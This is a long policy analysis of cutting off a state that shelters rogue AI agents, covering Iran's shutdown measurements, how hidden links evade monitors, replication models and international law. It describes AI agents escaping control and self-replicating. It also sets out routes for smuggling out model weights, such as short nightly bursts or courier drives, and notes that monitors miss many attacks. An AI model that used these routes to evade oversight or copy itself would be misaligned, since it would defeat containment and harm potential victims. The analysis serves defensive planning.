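Active probing means sending packets to addresses and recording which ones answer. IODA pings about 4.2 million blocks of 256 addresses at least once every ten minutes, and most devices answer pings automatically. IPinfo pings addresses worldwide once a week and breaks the results down by network. In the week of January 5, the number of Iranian addresses answering fell to about 0.5% of the previous week's level, and the number of networks with any answering address fell from 488 to 47 (Heywood and Martins, 2026, *Iran's internet has collapsed twice this year. Here's what we measured*).

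An unanswered packet is hard to interpret, because the address may be unused or a firewall may have dropped it. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka chose one address in each of 4,417 Iranian blocks and tested them repeatedly from Istanbul, Frankfurt, Amsterdam, Singapore and New York. In April 2026, about 97% of the addresses did not answer. When Iran restored service on May 26, the share of reachable addresses rose from about 2% to only 10.5%, partly because many of them probably had no machine behind them. They could still date the restoration, because about 430 of the addresses started answering all five cities within roughly 18 hours. The share of blocks with a visible route changed by only 0.2 percentage points.

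Internet scans can also make a country look more connected than it is. The security company Censys scans the internet and lists the machines it finds. Its report *Iran's Internet* shows that the number of visible machines at Iran's largest provider fell from 356,555 to 109,841 during the June 2025 cut. Some of the remaining machines may already have been unreachable, because Censys keeps unresponsive machines on its list for up to 72 hours.

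After both cuts in 2026, Censys listed more than 3.3 million Iranian machines, up from about 935,000. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka traced the increase to port 5353, which devices use to find each other on a local network. They queried every address in 20 blocks, and about 93% answered in tests from four of five cities. Every reply was the same 46 bytes, and some came from addresses that no device can have, because equipment at Iran's gateway was generating the replies.

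The false replies also spread during the second cut. Censys' count rose from about 11,000 machines on April 6 to 73,000 on May 19, which someone relying on scans alone could have mistaken for a gradual recovery. The researchers don't claim that Iran meant to mislead anyone, but a haven state could deliberately use the same technique to hide a few real machines among millions of false ones.

A third problem is that much of a network's traffic may bypass the country's gateway. IPinfo found ArvanCloud responding at about 103% of its earlier level in mid-April, but most of its traffic never passed Iran's gateway. It therefore probably didn't need Iran's exemption for approved users, though Heywood and Martins count it among the networks that fit that policy. TIC's network, which responded to IPinfo at 116% of its earlier level, is better evidence of an exemption.

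### Stray traffic

A network telescope is a block of unused internet addresses whose operator records everything that arrives. Nobody has an ordinary reason to contact these addresses, so most of the packets come from infected computers and from programs scanning the internet. IODA uses a telescope run by Merit Network, an American organization, and counts how many different addresses in a country send it packets each minute.

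A telescope records packets leaving the country, whereas a ping needs a working path in both directions. IODA's telescope data showed the first signs of a lasting recovery on January 24, 2026, three days before responses to its pings rose sharply.

The telescope is a good indicator of whether a population is online, because a country with millions of computers always has some that are infected or badly configured and send stray packets. A data center full of well-maintained servers may send none. If it were the only place in the country with a foreign connection, the telescope might record nothing.

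### Traffic volumes

Kentik collects flow records from its customers' routers. These summarize which addresses exchanged data and how much, without the contents. Cloudflare counts requests to the websites it delivers and to 1.1.1.1, its public DNS resolver. Both companies can see people using the internet, which routing records and pings can't show.

Their data also showed small flows during the January cut. Belson's *What we know about Iran's Internet shutdown* (2026) reports that traffic to Cloudflare on January 9 was less than 0.01% of its earlier peaks. Several Iranian universities came back online for about three and a half hours that day, but Belson couldn't tell whether this was intentional. Madory also used flow records to spot traffic that TIC was probably forwarding for approved users. During the wartime cut, ASL19's *Internet Shutdown For The Many, Access For The Few* (2026) found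 approved accounts still posting steadily on X, so anyone reading X could see that some people in Iran were connected.

If a country normally exchanges 1,000 gigabits per second with the outside world, 0.01% of that traffic would be enough to send a terabyte in about 22 hours.

Each company can measure only the traffic that reaches its own services or customers. The local disruptions in Iran before January 8 were too small to appear in Kentik's national figures. Relays also make traffic appear to come from somewhere else. At the height of the June 2025 cut, when Cloudflare's traffic from Iran was close to zero, Psiphon still had 1.5 million Iranian users, about a third of its usual number, according to Miaan Group. The websites they visited would normally have received the address of a Psiphon server abroad, so Cloudflare would not have counted those visits as Iranian. Many of these connections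 were too slow for anything beyond basic text, but an AI agent could send commands over them.

### Tests from inside

OONI's volunteers run an app that tries to reach websites and messaging services and publishes the results. The results can show how a censor blocks a site, which is hard to learn from abroad. During Iran's November 2019 shutdown, OONI kept receiving test results from several networks in the country, so the cut wasn't total.

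OONI's app needs an internet connection to deliver its results, so a severe cut also stops the results from getting out. Anonymous and colleagues found that OONI's last successful test before Iran's June 2025 blackout was at 12:55 UTC on June 18. There were none on June 19, almost none on June 20, and more on June 21. Someone who relied only on the researchers' own server in Iran would have dated the end of the cut to June 25, four days after some networks had begun to recover.

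Local reports can fill some of these gaps. Filterwatch learned about disruptions in particular Iranian districts from people living there, before national measurements showed anything. But IODA says it would be very risky to run its measurements inside Iran because the authorities would see them as seditious. A haven state could also arrest volunteers, or run the app on a disconnected part of its own network to fake convincing evidence of an outage.

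### A closer look at June 2025

Cui et al. (2026), in *Characterizing Iran's Phased National Internet Shutdown in 2025*, a Web Conference paper, tested which services still worked inside networks that routing data showed as connected. They continuously scanned all of Iran's IPv4 space for services such as websites, mail servers and VPN servers. They couldn't test everything quickly, so they scanned in random order, which made the results from any short period a broad sample of the country. They collected 8.65 million results and looked for large drops from a baseline that they kept updating.

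They found four phases:

1. A local disruption affected mainly infrastructure, such as DNS, time synchronization and VPN services.
2. Another local disruption moved toward services that carry information to the public. Cui et al. interpret both local disruptions as drills.
3. A nationwide blockade reached 98 of the 100 largest networks and 49 of the 50 most common services.
4. Service returned in stages, at different times on different networks.

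Cui et al. argue in *When Networks Stay Up, But Services Disappear* that journalists and policymakers should stop describing countries as simply online or offline. The evidence for the phases is fairly strong because it comes from many networks, but the evidence about who carried out the cut is weaker. Cui et al. infer from the uneven timing that enforcement was spread across networks, while Miaan Group describes a centralized system at the border. Outside measurements show which services stopped much more reliably than which equipment stopped them.

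A more important limit for isolation is that the method finds only services that accept connections from abroad. An agent can work entirely through connections it opens itself, in which case it would never appear in the scan.

### One cut, five measurements

The following measurements all describe the start of Iran's cut on February 28, 2026.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Allocated address blocks with a visible route (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka) | 86.0% on March 3, compared with 87.6% on January 5 |
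| Machines listed by Censys (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka) | 3.4 million on March 1, of which about 30,000 were still responding |
| Addresses answering IPinfo's pings (Heywood and Martins) | About 0.6% of the earlier level |
| Traffic seen by Cloudflare (Aceto and colleagues) | Less than 0.1% of the earlier maximum |
| NetBlocks' estimate of national connectivity (Aceto and colleagues) | About 4%, then about 1% a day later |

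The percentages differ partly because they measure different things. An address may answer pings without anyone using it, and thousands of people may share one address. A treaty or sanctions resolution that required a country to be "99% disconnected" would therefore have to specify the measurement.

### When the government wants to hide a link

Iran's government wanted most of its links shut, and it made little effort to hide the ones it kept. TIC's network still answered pings, and approved users appeared on foreign television. A haven state would want to hide any link it kept. It might let the coalition see a disconnected population while keeping one link open for the agents.

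If the haven state's carrier leases a private circuit to a friendly neighbor, a data center in the haven state could use addresses that belong to the neighbor's carrier. To a foreign bank, the data center's agents would look like customers in the neighboring country, as they would if they used a relay there. Routing records would show a path that ends at the neighbor's carrier, as they did before the isolation, and a network telescope or Cloudflare would count the traffic as the neighbor's.

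Ping reply times, which IPinfo uses to locate addresses, might still reveal the link. But if the data center is 200 kilometers beyond the neighbor's router, that distance adds only about 2 milliseconds to the round trip, which an indirect cable route could also explain. The carrier could remove even that clue by dropping the pings or having a router in the neighboring country answer them.

Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka's method for finding misplaced addresses wouldn't reveal this link either. They treated several networks as foreign, although databases placed them in Iran, because no Iranian network appeared on the paths to them. That was reasonable in Iran's case, but a domestic data center connected through a private circuit would also look foreign, since the public path ends where the circuit begins.

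Satellite links are also hard to see. Aceto and colleagues call them virtually invisible to the monitoring tools used to study the January cut. Satellite traffic joins the internet at a ground station, often in another country, and uses the satellite company's addresses. Analysts can sometimes match those addresses to the users' country, as with Starlink in Niger, but an operator helping the haven state could make this difficult.

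A link can also be open too briefly for monitors to detect. IPinfo's census runs weekly, and Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka repeated their longer series of tests about twice a day. Their routing snapshots from 2022, taken at about 3:30 a.m. in Iran, missed the nightly mobile curfews. IODA's measurements are much more frequent, but they would detect a short burst only if the link used an announced route, answered pings or leaked stray traffic. A link of one gigabit per second that opened for five minutes could send 37.5 gigabytes, so 27 nightly bursts could export a terabyte of model weights.

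### Why a negative result proves so little

Monitors can establish that a population is offline because it has many connections and uses them constantly. Suppose a million addresses in a country normally answer pings, and a monitor tests 10,000 of them at random. If 1% of the million still work, the monitor should find about 100. If only one still works, the monitor has a one-in-a-hundred chance of testing it. Testing all million would find that address if it answered, but the haven state can keep it from answering.

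A single post on X or completed OONI test proves that a country still has a connection, but unanswered pings can't prove that it has none, however many there are. Using several instruments together helps show whether ordinary people are online, because a fault in one rarely affects the others in the same way. It helps much less with finding a hidden link, because all the instruments miss a private circuit that uses a neighbor's addresses.

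A coalition could obtain better data than the public monitors have. Aceto and colleagues received traffic figures from one of TIC's foreign transit providers only under a nondisclosure agreement, but governments could order carriers and satellite companies under their jurisdiction to hand over such records. If the neighbor cooperated, inspectors could also visit its border stations and trace every fiber crossing from the haven state. These inspections would not reveal satellite dishes or crossings the neighbor didn't know about.

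## How far would isolation contain rogue AI agents?

Even if monitors could confirm that a haven state's links were closed, the coalition would still have to ask what the closure did to the agents. "Containing" them could mean any of three things:

1. No new copies of the agents leave the country.
2. Agents inside the country can't act outside it.
3. Copies already abroad lose contact with those inside.

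A coalition could achieve one of these goals without the others. For example, a tight speed cap would do much more to keep model weights in the country than to stop agents from defrauding people abroad. Isolation wouldn't destroy the agents, because it would leave their computers running.

### What the agents would lose and keep

Agents in an isolated country would lose direct contact with their foreign victims. They would also lose the money they were stealing or earning abroad, unless someone outside could collect it and spend it for them. They could no longer use computers they had rented or broken into in other countries. They also could not download software updates, newly published models or reports of security flaws, which help attackers keep up with defenders. Any agents that relied on a model running on a foreign company's servers would stop working at once.

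The number of agents that could keep running would depend on the AI chips inside the country. Barnett writes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a few large data centers, mostly in the United States, hold the great majority of the world's AI computing power. However, the number of chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly, and smuggling makes some of them hard to trace. Barnett also points out that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 processors to train but only a small cluster to run. A haven state wouldn't need its own AI industry to keep some agents running.

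Inside the country, the agents would still have computers, electricity and whatever protection the government gave them. They could also still reach local banks, companies and ministries. That might change the government's attitude if it had tolerated the agents only because their victims were foreigners.

A government that wanted to shelter the agents could partly make up for their lost internet access. Couriers could bring in software and data on portable drives, embassies could buy equipment, and intelligence officers abroad could carry out the agents' plans. These channels are slow and depend on people who might be caught or change their minds. Agents in a country that was trying to stop them would have to hire or deceive such helpers themselves.

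### Could new copies still leave?

If the agents run on a secret model, a copy can't work abroad until the model's weights get there. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which would take about nine days to transfer under a cap of 10 megabits per second.

An agent built on an open-weight model wouldn't have to send any weights, because the developer has published them and anyone abroad can download them. It would need to send out only its instructions, stored memory and tools. If these came to 10 megabytes, the same capped link would carry them in eight seconds.

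*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) lists ways agents could secretly add to their numbers. They could steal the keys that customers use to access a company's model, break into computers and install an open-weight model there, or copy their own weights to an outside server. Only the last of these requires sending a large file across the border. The paper also counts existing AI systems that join the group as new members, so agents with a text link might be able to recruit one abroad without copying anything.

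A courier could also carry the weights out on a one-terabyte drive, which fits in a pocket. Delivering the drive in 24 hours would move the data as fast as a link of about 93 megabits per second, nine times the capped speed. To prevent this, the coalition would need to search travelers and cargo, but it normally couldn't search diplomatic bags.

The coalition also couldn't be sure that no copy of the AI had left the country before the cut. Barnett explains that training a model puts copies of its weights on many chips and that developers save many intermediate versions. Nobody has a reliable way to prove to others that every copy is gone. If agents had sent a copy abroad early and it stayed inactive, outsiders might not learn of it for months.

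### Could agents inside still act abroad?

Isolation would be most effective at stopping agents from acting directly on foreign computers. Breaking into a bank's systems usually takes many exchanges, because the attacker tries something, reads the response and adjusts. If an intrusion took 200 exchanges, a satellite link with a half-second delay would add 100 seconds of waiting. If a courier took a day to bring back each response, the same intrusion would take more than six months, and the bank would probably have changed its systems by then.

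But a single working link, even a slow one, would bring the time back down to minutes. To protect foreign computers, the coalition would therefore have to find nearly every link the agents could use, including any the host had hidden.

Before a cut, the agents could also leave programs on foreign computers that act on a set date, or give human accomplices money and instructions. These plans couldn't adapt to events unless the people or programs abroad could make decisions themselves. Agents with enough warning would therefore do better to send out a complete copy, which could plan its own attacks. If the coalition failed to stop copies from getting out, closing the links would protect foreign victims only from the agents left behind.

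### Would copies abroad suffer from losing contact?

When McColo went offline, its customers' botnets stopped receiving orders and spam fell sharply. Rogue agents might have a similar weakness if they ran a large model in the haven state and used small programs abroad to carry out its decisions.

A complete copy of an agent needs no orders, so it could go on working after the cut. Losing contact might still harm it if agents achieve more in larger groups. Crawley and Tanaka built a simple mathematical model of this possibility. In each period, a group of $N$ agents works together on one attempt to obtain computers and set up more agents. The group also loses some members, for instance because defenders find them or they run out of money for computing. The number of agents changes according to

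$$\tau \frac{dN}{dt} = N\,[\kappa\, p(N) - \mu]$$

- $\tau$ is the average length of an attempt.
- $p(N)$ is the probability that an attempt by $N$ agents succeeds.
- $\kappa$ is the number of new agents per existing agent after a success.
- $\mu$ is the fraction of agents lost in each period.

The group grows if $p(N)$ is greater than $\mu/\kappa$ and shrinks if it is smaller. Crawley and Tanaka assume that a bigger group can search more possible lines of attack, which gives

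$$p(N) = 1 - (1 - p_{ref})\left(\frac{N}{N_{ref}}\right)^{-\beta}$$

Here $p_{ref}$ is the success rate measured for a group of $N_{ref}$ agents, and $\beta$ measures how much collaboration helps. In the paper's example, 16 agents succeed in 10% of attempts, a group needs a 20% success rate to replace its losses, and $\beta$ is 0.035. A group of more than about 463 agents would then grow, while a smaller one would die out.

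Suppose there were 600 such agents, half of them in the haven state. While connected, they would succeed in about 20.7% of attempts, so their numbers would rise. Isolation would split them into two groups of 300, each with a success rate of about 18.8%, so both groups would shrink.

That result is sensitive to $\beta$. If $\beta$ were 0.07 instead, the threshold would fall to about 86 agents, and both groups would keep growing. Crawley and Tanaka call their work a toy theory and don't claim to know whether current agents are near any threshold. They note that OpenAI has published cybersecurity results for groups of up to 16 agents, though it has run about 10,000 at once on a mathematics problem.

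Conditions would also differ on the two sides of the cut. If the host's protection halved the losses inside, a 10% success rate would be enough to replace them, and even 16 agents could maintain their numbers. But the model assumes that agents never run short of computers to take over, and in an isolated country they eventually would. The copies abroad would have more computers to attack but also more defenders looking for them. Separation would probably hurt the copies abroad more than those inside, unless a hidden link let the two groups keep sharing what they learned.

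### Why timing matters most

Suppose, for illustration, that one copy escapes from the haven state and the copies abroad double every 5 days. If the state is cut off 20 days later, the copies abroad have already doubled four times, to about 16. Cutting off the state doesn't stop them from continuing to double.

Suppose the haven state would send out another copy every 5 days if it stayed connected. The table shows how many copies would be abroad 40 days after the first one left, depending on when the state was cut off.

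| Time of the cut | Copies sent before the cut | Copies abroad on day 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any copy leaves | 0 | 0 |
| Day 3 | 1 | 256 |
| Day 8 | 2 | 384 |
| Day 19 | 4 | 480 |
| No cut | 9 | 511 |

A cut on day 19 would prevent only 31 of the 511 copies, or about 6%. The first copy and its descendants make up half of the total, because that copy has had the most time to multiply. Under these assumptions, almost all the benefit of isolation comes from cutting the country off before the first copy leaves or within a few days afterward.

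Cutting off a haven state late could still be worthwhile, but only if other countries were already good at finding and removing the agents. Suppose defenders abroad remove copies faster than the copies can multiply, so that the number abroad halves every 5 days. A haven state that sent out a new copy every 5 days would keep one or two copies running abroad indefinitely. If the coalition cut that state off, the remaining copies would probably disappear within a few weeks.

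Real growth wouldn't follow either pattern exactly. Copies might spread quickly through poorly protected computers and then stall, and copies that need expensive hardware would spread more slowly. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, the most capable models may need specialized infrastructure and much more hardware.

### Containing the agents without destroying them

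People worried that AI systems might spread in this way before the incidents of 2026. In November 2024, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. Vermeer cites it as one source for a scenario in which an AI copies itself across the world's computers and the copies coordinate over the internet. Barnett, also citing METR, writes that such systems might acquire computers, move their weights to new servers and adapt when people tried to shut them down. Some might spread widely and still be unable to do great harm, but he thinks a dangerous one could be extremely hard to shut down.

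Rogue agents are difficult to contain partly because nobody has the authority to stop every copy when the copies run on systems that no single organization controls. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents on such systems that keep running after their owner believes it has shut them down.

In 2026, AI agents worked together to reach outside systems without authorization, which supports part of the METR scenario. But Crawley and Tanaka write that nobody has yet observed a population of agents that multiplies on its own.

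Vermeer considered whether shutting down the entire internet would work against a rogue AI that had already spread or was about to. He concluded that withdrawing the routes between networks might contain the AI, but people would still have to eradicate it by other means, and organize this without the internet. He doubted that the shutdown would even contain the AI, because containment would fail if the AI could quickly set up new routes through smaller networks and private links.

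Isolating one country is technically easier than a global shutdown, but Vermeer studied the latter partly because it could reach copies of the agents in many countries at once. Isolating a haven state would not affect copies outside it, so it is suited to the period when most of the agents are still in one place, which is earlier than the stage he analyzed.

Isolation could also make the rogue agents harder to eradicate. Vermeer discusses "hunter/killer AI", a specialized system that would break into infected computers and remove the rogue AI. He calls such tools speculative and warns that people might lose control of them too. He suggests that governments could use them first and then shut down the internet to keep any remaining copies of the rogue AI from spreading. A coalition that isolated a haven state before trying this would have closed the links that its own tools, or human hackers,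 needed to get in. The coalition could leave one monitored link open, but the rogue agents might use it as well.

If the coalition had no way to remove the agents, it would have to wait for the haven state's government to act. In the meantime, it could search for copies abroad and fix the weaknesses that the agents had exploited. But agents with enough chips might become more capable during a long isolation. Barnett warns that a model able to automate AI research could drive rapid progress just by running, without the huge computing power needed for training.

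### What players proposed in RAND's exercise

RAND has also tested how officials might respond to a rogue AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called "Robot Insurgency", which began in spring 2025. A total of 50 people, including current and former US officials and RAND analysts, played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, which advises the president.

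The exercise began with a cyberattack that hit vehicles, drones, and water and power systems and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. Players thought an attack by China would be an act of war and would call for deterring China in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading. They didn't think the United States could do both, so the response depended on identifying the attacker. Whoever was to blame, they favored isolating data centers that might be compromised.

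In the second half, players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide. They proposed responses ranging from isolating an infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area. Players in all four runs wanted a back channel to Beijing set up in advance for such emergencies. Those in one run pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the communications networks that governments would need to coordinate a response.

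Players in every run also wanted to disconnect vulnerable infrastructure and turn off infected machines at home, but they thought the US government had little ability to do so. They didn't know which systems were most at risk, and the government would need help from the companies that built and operated them, including some abroad.

Smith and colleagues record no proposal to cut off a third country. The scenario gave players little reason to suggest one, because the agents had already spread everywhere when the players learned about them. The exercise is better evidence of what American officials might ask for in a crisis than of what would work. The exercise also isn't independent of Vermeer's analysis, since he co-wrote the report on it.

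### When isolation would help most

Isolation would work best if the coalition detected the agents early. In Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, OpenAI claims that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI made that judgment in hindsight, about an attack it already understood. Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten.

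These systems monitor agents on the companies' own computers. Agents on a rented server in a haven state might go unmonitored, and the first warning could come from a victim abroad. The coalition would then have to trace the attack to that country and agree on a response. If copies abroad doubled every 5 days, there would be about seven times as many after two weeks of negotiation. Governments could shorten that delay by agreeing beforehand on what evidence would trigger a cut and which companies would carry it out.

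Containment would also be easier if few copies had left the country. Police and hosting companies might be able to find a handful of copies, and on Crawley and Tanaka's model, a small number might die out without intervention. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop further spread if only a limited group of people had received the weights. But they would find it very hard to confirm that nobody in the group had made another copy.

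The large size of model weights would help contain the agents only if they depended on a secret model, the remaining links were slow and couriers couldn't get through. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* mentions another possible safeguard, designing models to run only on particular hardware so that a stolen copy would be useless elsewhere. It puts this in its lowest category of technical readiness, for ideas without a working prototype.

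Isolation would work best on a haven state with few links abroad and no friendly neighbor that could provide new ones. Cuba would be much easier to isolate than Russia. But agents would have reason to prefer countries with many data centers, which usually have many links abroad. The country easiest to isolate might have only enough chips to run a few agents. Isolating it could still be useful, because a few agents with a working link could send copies of themselves to places with far more computers.

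## Does international law allow a country to be cut off?

No treaty deals specifically with cutting a country off from the internet, and most of the relevant rules date from the telegraph and radio eras. They leave a state largely free to refuse traffic on its own networks but much less free to interfere with anyone else's.

### An order from the Security Council

The strongest legal basis would be a decision of the UN Security Council. Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the Council must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Article 41 then allows it to order measures short of armed force, including the interruption of "postal, telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication". The internet is plainly a means of communication, although it did not exist when the Charter was written in 1945.

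An attack by rogue agents could count as a threat to the peace even if no government had ordered it. In 2014, the Security Council called the Ebola epidemic in West Africa a threat to the peace. In 1999, it said the same of the Taliban's refusal to hand over Osama bin Laden. That refusal resembles a state's refusal to act against rogue agents on its territory.

A Security Council order would bind every UN member, and Article 103 of the UN Charter gives Charter obligations priority over other treaties. It would therefore bind the home government of Dune, the transit provider that kept serving the haven state in the earlier example, and any neighboring country offering a replacement cable. No other legal route can require an unwilling third country to take part.

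However, the order needs nine of the Council's 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only from votes on settling disputes peacefully, so a permanent member could veto sanctions against itself. A coalition could not expect a Council order against China, Russia or a close ally of either.

The Council probably came closest to using the communications clause over Rhodesia, where a white minority government had declared independence from Britain. On March 17, 1970, Britain and the United States vetoed a draft resolution that would have required all states to cut postal, telegraphic and wireless links with Rhodesia. The next day, the Council passed a weaker text, Resolution 277, which required states to end diplomatic relations and interrupt transport but not to cut communications.

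The UN Security Council exempted telecommunications and post when it banned most services to businesses in Yugoslavia in April 1993. Its sanctions on North Korea cover arms, coal, oil, banking and workers abroad, but have never required China Unicom to stop carrying the country's internet traffic. Governments that impose sanctions usually want the population to be able to hear from the outside world, so changing this practice would take an unusual threat.

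### A state's power over its own services

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the UN agency that coordinates telecommunications, and almost every state belongs to it. Article 34 of its constitution lets a member cut off private communications that appear dangerous to its security or contrary to its laws. Article 35 lets a member suspend its international telecommunication service entirely, or only for "certain relations" or certain kinds of traffic, whether outgoing, incoming or in transit. The member must immediately notify the others through the ITU's secretary-general, but it doesn't need their consent. The first international telegraph convention, signed in 1865, contained a similar right.

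A state could therefore suspend service with one country and keep it with all others. Article 35 does not prevent ten states from doing so on the same day, but each member holds the right separately and can suspend only its own service. If Germany, Japan and the United States suspended service with the haven state, Dune's government would have no duty to follow them. The article also does not permit anyone to hack the haven state's routers, forge routing announcements in its name or cut a cable outside the suspending state's territory.

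A second uncertainty concerns companies that operate abroad. A Swedish carrier might sell transit to the haven state's carrier at an exchange point in Singapore. Sweden's notice to the ITU would clearly cover traffic entering or crossing Sweden, but stopping the sale in Singapore would require a Swedish or European law that applies to the company wherever it trades.

Dropping a country's carriers might also break trade commitments, because many members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have promised to let foreign telecom companies operate in their markets. The WTO's agreement on services has an exception for measures that a state considers necessary for its essential security during a war or other emergency in international relations. In 2019, a WTO panel applied a nearly identical exception in the agreement on goods to Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit. It accepted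 Russia's defense but held that judges could check whether an emergency existed. A coalition responding to attacks on hospitals could probably show that one did.

### Orders to carriers and cancelled contracts

Each member of the coalition would need authority under its own law to order companies to disconnect the haven state. American sanctions normally rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the president ban dealings with a foreign country after declaring an emergency. But the act doesn't let the president regulate, even indirectly, personal communications that transfer nothing of value. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the US Treasury issued a general license that allowed telecom and internet services to continue despite the sanctions.

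US courts came close to ruling on this question in 2020, when the Commerce Department tried to ban a list of services to the video app TikTok, including internet transit and peering. Federal judges blocked the bans, finding that they probably exceeded the president's powers under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which protects exchanges of information and personal communications. A ban on selling transit to a whole country would affect far more messages. The government could answer that it was regulating a paid contract between companies, and that the emergency was much more serious.

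A president might instead use the Communications Act of 1934, which gives the government powers over communication facilities in wartime and some emergencies. Opderbeck notes in *Untwisting the Security of Undersea Internet Cables* that since the Obama administration, US officials have suggested that the president has emergency powers to shut down the internet. The act predates the internet, and no president has tested this reading. Congress could remove the doubt by passing a law in advance.

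In the European Union, all 27 governments would have to agree to sanctions. They did so within days in March 2022, when they banned the Russian broadcasters RT and Sputnik, requiring internet providers to block them. The EU's General Court upheld the ban on RT's French channel that July, partly because the ban was temporary and aimed at propaganda for an ongoing war. The ruling therefore offers limited support for blocking every website in a country.

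Carriers can also stop serving a country without a government order, as Cogent did with its Russian customers in 2022. International law binds states and rarely regulates a company's choice of customers. Some national laws do regulate it, for instance by requiring telephone companies to serve everyone on equal terms. Opderbeck describes proposals to apply similar duties to the American companies that run the internet's backbone. A federal appeals court struck down the most recent US net-neutrality rules in 2025, so American carriers have considerable freedom to refuse a foreign network's business. But if several competitors agreed to drop the haven state's carrier, they could face antitrust claims, and a government order would protect them better than an official's informal request.

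### Responding to the haven state's own breach

International law permits a state to refuse a service it never promised, even though this is an unfriendly act. The state needs a legal excuse only if it breaks an obligation, such as an agreement to keep a jointly owned cable open. The usual excuse is a countermeasure, a breach in response to another state's earlier breach. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. These articles are not a treaty, but courts often rely on them.

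The injured state must first show that the haven state has broken international law. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. Albania had to pay for damage to British warships because the court concluded that it must have known about the mines in its waters and had given no warning. By analogy, a government that knows which data center a rogue AI is using to attack foreign hospitals and does nothing would probably be in breach. Governments disagree about whether the principle binds them in the same way in cyberspace, and some treat it as a voluntary norm.

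The coalition would have a harder time building a case against a government that tries to stop the agents and fails, because states generally have to make reasonable efforts, not guarantee success. The coalition might then have to plead necessity, which the Commission's articles allow only when breaking an obligation is the sole way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The plea also fails if the breach would seriously damage another state's essential interests, and cutting off an entire population might well do so.

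Even against a government that is clearly at fault, countermeasures have limits:

- The purpose has to be getting the haven state to comply, so punishment is not allowed. The measures have to stop once the state complies.
- The injured state has to demand that the breach end and offer to negotiate. It can skip the notice and the offer if it urgently needs to protect its rights.
- The measures have to be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible, which favors routing changes over cutting cables.
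- They can't involve the use of force or violate fundamental human rights.
- They can be directed only at the state that committed the breach. If the coalition's measures also violated the rights of Kazakhstan or Mongolia, the haven state's misconduct would not excuse that.

If agents in the haven state had attacked only French hospitals, France could take countermeasures, but it is disputed whether Japan could do so on France's behalf. The Commission left the question open. In 2019, Estonia's president argued that states should be able to help a victim of a cyberattack in this way, while France's defense ministry rejected the idea. Rogue agents would probably attack many countries, and each victim could then act in its own right. A state that only refuses its own services to the haven state does not need to justify this as a countermeasure.

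### Cutting cables in peace and war

In peacetime, the law protects cables mainly by requiring states to punish people who break them. The 1884 convention on submarine telegraph cables makes it an offense to damage one outside territorial waters, deliberately or through culpable negligence. Its modern successor, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, requires states to pass laws against the same conduct. The penalties can be small. Frazier notes that US law, unchanged since 1888, sets a fine of $5,000 for breaking a cable deliberately and $500 for breaking one negligently, while New Zealand imposes a penalty of $152,530.

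These rules don't work well against a navy. Opderbeck explains that outside territorial waters, a state can generally enforce its sabotage laws only against ships flying its own flag, and that warships are immune from every other state's jurisdiction. Some lawyers have proposed treating cable sabotage as piracy, which any state may suppress. That wouldn't cover a warship following orders, because the legal definition of piracy is limited to acts that private ships commit for private ends. The crew of a coalition warship that cut a cable would risk prosecution only by their own government.

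The coalition could still be acting illegally. Every state has a right to lay cables on the high seas, and the haven state, the cable's owners and other countries that used it could all demand compensation.

The law is clearer near the coast. A state controls the waters within 12 nautical miles of its shore, and the law of the sea lets it set conditions for cables that enter them. A coalition member could therefore lawfully order a cable landing station on its own coast to shut down. However, a ship that entered the haven state's territorial waters to cut the other end would violate that state's sovereignty. Foreign ships may pass through these waters, but they lose that right if they interfere with the coastal state's communications. A coalition that attacked a land line in a neighboring country without permission would also violate that country's sovereignty.

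Cutting a cable might also count as a use of force, which the UN Charter forbids except in self-defense or with the Security Council's authorization. Opderbeck thinks it is unclear whether cable sabotage would be an act of war. Using warships to drive off a repair vessel would look more like a use of force.

Navies have much more freedom to cut cables in wartime, and the 1884 convention does not restrict belligerents' actions. In 1898, during the Spanish-American War, the US Navy cut a British company's cable between Manila and Hong Kong. Britain took the company's compensation claim to an international tribunal, which rejected it in 1923.

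The Hague Regulations of 1907, the main treaty rules on land warfare at the time of the 1914 cable cuts, protect a cable only if it connects occupied territory with a neutral country. An army may seize or destroy such a cable only in cases of absolute necessity, and it must restore the cable and pay compensation after the war. This rule would protect a cable from the haven state to a neutral neighbor only if the coalition occupied the part of the haven state where the cable lands.

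More recent law requires armed forces to attack only military objectives and to weigh the expected harm to civilians. A fiber cable carries both military and civilian traffic. According to Opderbeck, the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential study by legal experts of how international law applies to cyber operations, leaves it uncertain whether a cable on the high seas can be a lawful target. The case for cutting the cable would be weaker if it also served neutral countries.

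A coalition couldn't declare war merely to gain these freedoms, because it would first need a lawful reason to use force. The UN Charter permits self-defense against an "armed attack". Theft from banks would not qualify, but an attack that killed as many people as a bombing might. The United States has claimed since 2014 that it may use force in Syria against armed groups that the government there is "unwilling or unable" to stop. That phrase describes a haven state almost exactly, but many governments and lawyers reject the doctrine, and nobody has applied it to software.

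### Starlink in Iran

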